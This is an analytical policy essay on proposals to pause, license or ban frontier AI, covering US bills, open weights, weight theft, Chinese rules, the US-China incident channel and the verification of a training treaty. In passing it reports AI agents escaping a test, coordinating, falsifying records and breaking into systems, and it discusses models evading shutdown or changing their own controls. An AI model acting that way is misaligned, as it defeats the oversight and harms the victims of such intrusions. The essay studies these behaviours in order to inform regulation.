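The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Whitesides's House office echoes this request in announcing a bill. The tools would make a later slowdown possible without stopping any work now. *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (Isidore, 2026) describes a similar proposal, Anthropic's call in June for a "brake pedal". Such tools are worth developing before anyone agrees on when to use them, but governments still have to decide who may use them.

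The Sanders-Casar bill would immediately pause work on the AI systems it covers. According to The Standard, these are systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses, and the new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Read literally, this would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw, so the pause needs an exception for repairs.

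The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules, whether or not advanced AI had become any safer. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the department with people who would approve everything, while a hostile Senate could leave it half empty for years. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, the Senate took three years to confirm a director. A better condition would be that the department had accepted a safety case for the particular training run.

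Sanders had proposed an indirect pause in March. His earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, so the bill would do little about a danger in the next year or two. The sponsors' notes, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quote the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a request the companies ignored.

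The advocacy group Irreplaceable makes the broadest demand, a halt to all frontier AI development, and began a seven-figure campaign for it in early December. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a halt would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. AP reports that the campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which asked both superpowers to stop together. The earlier campaign drew enormous crowds and got a non-binding resolution through the House in 1983, but neither superpower froze its arsenal.

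### A permanent ban

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence, but its definition of the term has changed. The version announced on 3 September defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so, according to *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. The version Sanders and Casar introduced three weeks later defines it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

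The change could affect which models the definition covers. Suppose a model outperforms the average professional in 70 of 100 occupations, but the best professional in only 20. The earlier wording would cover it, since 70 occupations is surely a broad range. The later wording would cover it only if "human" means an average professional, and a court would have to guess whether it does. Congress Docket summarises the definition in a rival bill, S. 2938, as including long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance.

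According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*, the bill also bans systems that show "precursor" traits of superintelligence, and this ban may matter sooner. These traits include evading shutdown instructions, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving weapon designs and recursive self-improvement. Crowell & Moring describe similar traits as part of the definition of superintelligence itself. Under either reading, the bill might already cover the model behind the Hugging Face attack. The department would supervise the removal of such abilities, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a model's skill at hacking while keeping its skill at programming.

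The penalties make vague wording a serious problem. A company could face forced dissolution, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

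The proposals differ in what they would stop and who would decide:

| Proposal | What it would stop | Who or what could end the restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | Nothing by law; companies would coordinate a slower pace | The companies, with governments later | Voluntary proposal |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet; it asks for the tools to slow down | Not specified | Employees' letter |
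| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that improve themselves or change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls | A new agency, once federal safeguards exist | Planned bill |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Training or changing systems above 10^25 operations; deploying unreleased ones | The new department, by becoming fully staffed and making rules | Bill, in committee |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence and systems with its precursor traits | Only Congress | Same bill |
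| Irreplaceable campaign | All frontier development | Congress | Campaign demand |

### What counts as self-improvement

Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement, which is a method, from superintelligence, which is a level of ability. A law that bans one could therefore fail to cover the other. Human researchers might build a superintelligence without much help from AI, and a fairly weak model might improve itself slowly.

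Legislators disagree about what to forbid. Stan reports that Khanna's bill would ban models that improve themselves, while Crowell & Moring describes a ban on models *capable* of doing so. The second version could cover any model good enough at programming, even one its developer uses only to answer customers' emails. Crowell & Moring writes that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban the practice where "AI systems themselves design more capable AI systems".

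Lorica asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, and then whether it would count if the agent also ran experiments and selected the best results. The answer depends on whether the law is about AI that contributes to a better model or about AI that works without human approval:

| What the agent does | What people still do | Covered by a ban on contributing? | Covered by a ban on acting without approval? |
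|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the training code faster | Choose the experiments and review the code | Yes | No |
| Also runs the experiments and picks the best result | Choose the question and approve the result | Yes | Probably not |
| Also decides which experiments to run | Approve the next training run | Yes | Depends on how careful the approval is |
| Also starts the next training run | Nothing | Yes | Yes |

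A ban on AI contributing to AI development would cover ordinary work at every frontier company today. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Ya Libnan's *When the creators of Artificial Intelligence ask for time* (2026). A ban on AI acting without human approval might cover almost nothing, because a company can have a person approve whatever the agents suggest. An engineer who spends eight hours reviewing 200 proposed changes would have 2.4 minutes for each.

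The companies' own measurements don't resolve this. Anthropic said in a September post that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI also says fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today, according to Ya Libnan.

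These numbers measure different things, and the share of code is a particularly bad guide to speed. If AI did 80% of all the work instantly, research would go 1 / 0.2 = 5 times as fast. Anthropic's November estimate was only 1.88 times, which the same formula gives if AI instantly does about 47% of the work. Researchers also spend time choosing questions, interpreting results and waiting for experiments to finish, and faster coding doesn't shorten that time much.

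A law could use a certain speed-up from AI as its trigger, such as a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic found no such doubling in November, but neither its estimate nor METR's was precise enough to rule one out. A company could easily argue that it was above or below such a threshold.

It would be better to regulate particular acts. One clause of Khanna's bill would do this by forbidding a model from changing its own containment or shutdown controls. An inspector can check this by looking at the agent's permissions. The law could also require a named person to read the safety case and approve each large training run, and limit the computing power that agents may use for unreviewed experiments. This limit would be one way to implement the cap on recursive self-improvement that California's November report suggests.

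Representative George Whitesides would start with measurement. His proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI, the government's testing centre, to track how well models develop other models. Federal evaluators could request companies' estimates of how much work they complete without human review. These estimates are close to what a regulator most needs to know, but evaluators could not demand them. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, calls for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026). Limits on specific permissions could start quickly, while a general ban would be delayed by the difficulty of defining recursive self-improvement.

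### Objections to requiring permission

**Lost benefits.** Delaying AI could lead to more deaths if it would otherwise cure diseases sooner. Regulation contributed to a similar loss with nuclear power. Partly because of it, American utilities ordered almost no reactors for three decades after the late 1970s and kept burning coal, which killed people. About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive now, that delay would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A 12-day delay would need to cut it by more than about 0.025 points.

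Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, Common Dreams reports. By his estimate, a year's pause would have to remove only about a thirteenth of that risk to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should reject the year's pause but might still accept the hold points. Both should want to know what researchers would do with the time, because if nobody learns anything during a pause, it delays the danger without reducing it.

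**Rivals abroad.** The Free State Foundation (2026), an American free-market think tank, objects that a moratorium on data centres would let foreign competitors move ahead. This is a serious problem for any long pause by one country. If a careful developer stops for two years and a careless one is only a year behind, the careless one may build the dangerous system first. But being first doesn't help a country that can't control what it has built. A short pause also takes away less of a leader's advantage than a long one, and hold points of a few days would hardly change who is ahead. The objection therefore counts most against a permanent ban that other countries don't join. Both bills in Congress address this by calling for international agreements, though whether states could verify them is a separate question.

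Licensing could entrench large firms, because they can more easily afford lawyers and evaluators. The Sanders-Casar pause would apparently let companies keep selling models they had already released while newcomers couldn't finish training theirs. Companies that coordinate on the pace of progress could also form a cartel, and might break antitrust law unless the government supervised them. High compute thresholds would help, because a firm that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for a safety case. The state could also fund reviews through a levy on developers and bar incumbents from helping to write their competitors' tests. Some loss of competition still seems likely, which is a reason to license only the most dangerous activities.

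**Abuse of licensing power.** An agency that decides who may train the most capable models could favour the president's friends or demand access for surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power applies to governments as well as companies. The Sanders-Casar department would increase this risk unnecessarily, because the president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will. An independent commission with fixed terms, published reasons and quick appeals to a court would be safer. Government laboratories should need licences too, or development of the most powerful models might move there. These safeguards would not remove the danger, but companies without outside oversight also hold a great deal of power.

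A related complaint is that officials don't know enough about AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress is less qualified than the people building the technology, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Congress also lacks expertise in aircraft design, so it created an agency that employs experts in it.

**Speculative harm.** CEI's *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks* argues that "Terminator scenarios" distract from the more pressing threat of bad actors. Rafizadeh, in *AI*, takes the danger seriously but concedes that extreme scenarios are speculative and that no superintelligent system has shown such ambitions. Current models are also unreliable and need a lot of computing power, so they may be much further from stage 4 than the warnings suggest.

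The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that models can escape a test, coordinate and falsify records, abilities that critics called hypothetical in 2024. They didn't show that a model could survive a determined effort to shut it down. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The incidents seem to be too weak as evidence to justify a permanent criminal ban on something nobody has defined well, but they do justify requiring a safety case, because a review takes days and a developer that can't explain how it will contain its next model shouldn't yet be training it.

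## Risks that cross borders

A safety case protects people only from developers that some government can require to write one. A country with excellent rules could still be harmed by a model that a foreign company trained, a thief copied, or a developer published for anyone to download. AI agents can also cause harm far from the company that runs them, as when an OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare portal.

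The EU's AI Act covers any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The EU can enforce this against a company that wants European customers, but a company with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore a fine, and anyone in Europe could still download its model. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, concluded in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that single countries struggle to impose effective constraints on AI, although none can avoid its effects.

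### How much time a restriction buys

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, open models that trail by four months can do tasks half as long as the best closed models can, and those that trail by seven months can do tasks about 30% as long.

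Suppose a government restricts one developer's model because it is dangerous. The restriction keeps that level of ability from the public for roughly

min(L, C) − s

months, where L is the lag of open models, C is the time until another company releases a similar closed model without the restriction, and s is how long the first model was on sale before the government acted.

| Situation | If open models lag by 4 months | If they lag by 7 months |
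|---|---|---|
| The restriction starts before release, and no rival releases a similar model | 4 months | 7 months |
| The restriction starts two months after release | 2 months | 5 months |
| The restriction starts before release, but a rival releases a similar model a month later | 1 month | 1 month |

The formula assumes that the lag stays constant and is the same for every ability, but neither is certain. Developers may tune open models to do well on popular benchmarks, in which case the real lag is longer. The lag may also be longer behind a model that only its developer can use, because open developers sometimes train on the answers of stronger closed models and couldn't do that with this one. The formula also assumes that attackers can afford the hardware to run the open model.

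Defenders can still use a few months to fix flaws in their software, as Anthropic intended when it restricted Mythos Preview. But the delay helps much less in biology, since nobody can vaccinate the whole population in four months against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Legislation also takes longer than a few months, and open models could catch up at least twice in the roughly 18 months between the Hugging Face attack and California's next law.

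### Weights that are already out

No regulator can recall published weights. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on an ordinary portable drive. An authority can order websites to remove the model and cloud companies to stop offering it. Such orders make the model harder for casual users to get, but a determined attacker will have kept a copy or find one on a file-sharing network.

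The important decision therefore comes before publication. Testers should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and should measure what the model can do without them. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it did a version of this by training one of them to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. A law could require such a test for every open model above a certain capability. It could also require developers to offer the model through their own servers for a few months before publishing it, while they can still withdraw it.

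Governments have good reasons not to go further and ban open models. Researchers can examine them closely, small companies can use them without depending on a rival, and defenders can run them on confidential data. A ban in one country would also leave foreign models available. These benefits probably outweigh the risk for most models, but they are a poor reason to publish one that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

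Theft is different because the developer can sometimes prevent it. Copying a model of one terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes

8 × 10^12 bits / 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, and its security staff have a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. They don't stop an employee with physical access from copying the weights onto a drive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights and concludes that protection against the most capable states would require much more investment.

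Once a thief has a model's weights, the developer can't switch off the stolen copy. The developer can warn governments and cloud companies to look for it on rented machines, but that won't help if the thief is a foreign intelligence service, which would use its own. Officials have to assume that the thief can use all of the model's abilities without safeguards. Officials would want to know about a theft quickly, so California should drop SB 53's condition that a theft of weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury.

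### China's rules

Many of the strongest open models come from China, so it matters how China governs its developers. Chinese law uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and its AI rules deal with political stability and technical failure together.

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before offering the service to the public in China. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in very general terms to monitoring and assessing AI risks.

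The Interim Measures exclude research and development that doesn't serve the Chinese public, so they have much the same gap as the AI Act for agents that escape from a test at a Chinese laboratory. They also might not cover a company that only publishes model weights for foreigners to download.

China's national AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control much more directly than SB 53 does. The first version, from September 2024, warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version followed a year later. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report presents China's recent documents as guidelines for trustworthy AI that address loss of control, along with measures for technical supervision. The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

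Emergency planning has gone further. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report significant cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These deadlines are far shorter than any in the American or European laws on frontier models. But the rules mostly cover damage to an operator's own network, so the victim of an attack by AI agents would clearly have to report it, but it is less clear whether the company that ran the agents would.

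China's known enforcement mainly targets content and unregistered services. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the authorities acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that swapped faces or cloned voices without consent. There seems to be no public case of them stopping a company from training a model because people might lose control of it, though outsiders would have trouble finding out whether they had. They could probably do so faster than any Western regulator, because a Chinese company has little chance of resisting an order in court.

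### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. Later that month, presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the talks. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two governments would meet again by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

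It is unclear whether that meeting took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that its agenda should cover what developers must do before release. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. China's account was more cautious. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, it included keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of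 military AI* points out that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

The incident channel has the same kind of gap. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments also haven't published a definition of an incident, and experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on what would count as one. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks an agent getting into websites in either country without permission is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

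Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, is more specific about what the channel needs. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it wants the two sides to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side doesn't comply. The list is sensible, although it is hard to imagine two competing governments agreeing on the last item.

The channel's most valuable use would be to prevent a misunderstanding. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either side would assure the other that it wasn't under deliberate attack. A call would help only if the caller knew what had happened, and during the July attack OpenAI didn't know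 that its own agents were responsible, so an American official would have had nothing to tell Beijing. Triolo says both countries first need laws requiring their major companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law.

Calls between governments during a crisis also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue also depends on trade relations, because China handles the follow-up under the trade consultation mechanism. A dispute over tariffs or chips might interrupt the dialogue just when an incident made it necessary.

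### How many countries could send a warning

Few other countries have the domestic reporting system that Triolo describes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, using information public by 31 August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had "relatively stable arrangements" for incident reporting and near-miss sharing, and the same was true of deployment controls.

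The method would give a low score to a country that keeps its arrangements secret, and could give a high score to one with a law that looks strong but isn't enforced. The writing group was mostly Chinese and Chinese AI companies were among the contributors, though a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme. The sample isn't meant to represent the world, and the conference warns against treating the results as a ranking.

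The number of countries that adopt a rule is also only a rough guide to safety. Frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries, so a reporting duty in the United States and China would reveal more than the same duty in 20 others. But victims can be anywhere, so every country needs at least an office that can receive a warning, with staff who know which networks to check.

### What international bodies can do

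Several international arrangements cover AI, but none of them was designed to control a dangerous training run:

| Arrangement | What it can require | What it can verify | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel and dialogue | Nothing that either side has published | Nothing | Nothing |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Nothing; members choose what to join | Members can test a model together if its developer gives them access | Nothing |
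| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from AI risks | States report on their own measures | Nothing directly; each state must consider whether certain uses need a ban |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Nothing | It reviews published evidence and can't inspect a laboratory | Nothing |

The safety institutes do the most useful technical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, formed a network in November 2024, and they have run joint tests to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. Any treaty would need that groundwork. China has the strongest open models but isn't a member, which limits what the network can do there.

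The Council of Europe convention is the only one of the four that creates binding duties, and only for states that ratify it. It excludes national defence. It also excludes research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could argue about whether an escaped agent meets that condition, much as they do about the AI Act.

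The UN panel's 40 experts summarize the evidence each year. Most countries have no frontier AI developers, and the panel gives their governments an assessment that neither the US government nor a company wrote. It advises on policy without prescribing any, and its remit excludes military AI.

### Verifying a treaty on training

A treaty could forbid training runs above a certain size unless an international reviewer had accepted a safety case. Other states would then need a way to detect cheating. They can't see an algorithm, but a large training run needs a great many specialised chips. Take a chip such as Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 operations a second and in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes

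10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips, which draw roughly 40 megawatts with their cooling. A data centre of that size is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how the checks might work. States would track chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which training run each one came from. The inspectors could then rerun a short part of the training to check that the owner's records were accurate.

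The sample can be quite small. If inspectors check one registered chip in 10,000 at random during the run, the chance of finding at least one of the 29,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^29,000 ≈ 94%

But more efficient methods might let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute. This could happen in about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year. The developer would then need only 2,900 chips and four megawatts of power, and the same inspection would have about a 25% chance of catching it. The treaty would have to lower its limit and check more chips as methods improved.

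Chips outside the register are a bigger problem. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a paper published by the think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median would be enough for nearly five runs of this size at once. Chips already sold also lack the features that Shavit's plan needs, so inspectors would at first have to rely on visits, power records and informants.

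### Lessons from nuclear and chemical weapons

Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium because both are rare and hard to produce. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting Iraq's declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 war. States then agreed on rules that let inspectors look beyond declared sites, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

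The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match, because the chemical industry uses many of the ingredients of chemical weapons to make ordinary products. Inspectors visit commercial plants and have confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. No member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, probably because accusing another government is politically risky.

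The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after signing it. An AI treaty that relied on promises would probably work no better.

Only a few places can make advanced chips, but anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them. A treaty would therefore have a better chance of preventing a dangerous model from being built than of controlling one that already exists. It would also have to work quickly, because a data centre that serves chatbot users could start a forbidden training run the next day, whereas a uranium enrichment plant takes years to build and inspectors can see the work.

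### Would a treaty hold?

Many experts doubt that the United States and China would sign an arms control treaty for AI. The Straits Times quotes Chan as calling one "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow, VOA reports. The United States is ahead and wants to stay there, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in United Daily News. The US government therefore has little reason to accept a limit on that lead, and in the week of the Shenzhen summit it tightened restrictions on the chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad.

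Inspections would also expose secrets. An inspector who can tell whether a training run is forbidden may learn how the developer trains its models, and military laboratories would resist most. If a nuclear power cheated, nobody could easily punish it.

Some of these objections apply less to AI than to older weapons. A country that secretly builds an AI system it can't control endangers itself, whereas it would expect to control a bomb. Both governments therefore have a selfish reason to avoid stage 4 if they believe in the danger. The treaty can also work without catching every violation, as long as it exposes cheating early enough for others to respond. Detecting a training run and reacting to it must together take less time than the run itself. If inspectors find a 100-day run after 30 days, other states have 70 days to demand that it stop, cut off chip supplies or threaten sanctions.

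Belief in the danger seems to be missing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange practices for testing models before release, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A full treaty therefore looks unachievable for now. The two governments could still agree on what counts as an incident and test the alert channel in exercises. They could also start developing chip checks that don't reveal trade secrets, because these will take years and no treaty could rely on them until they work.
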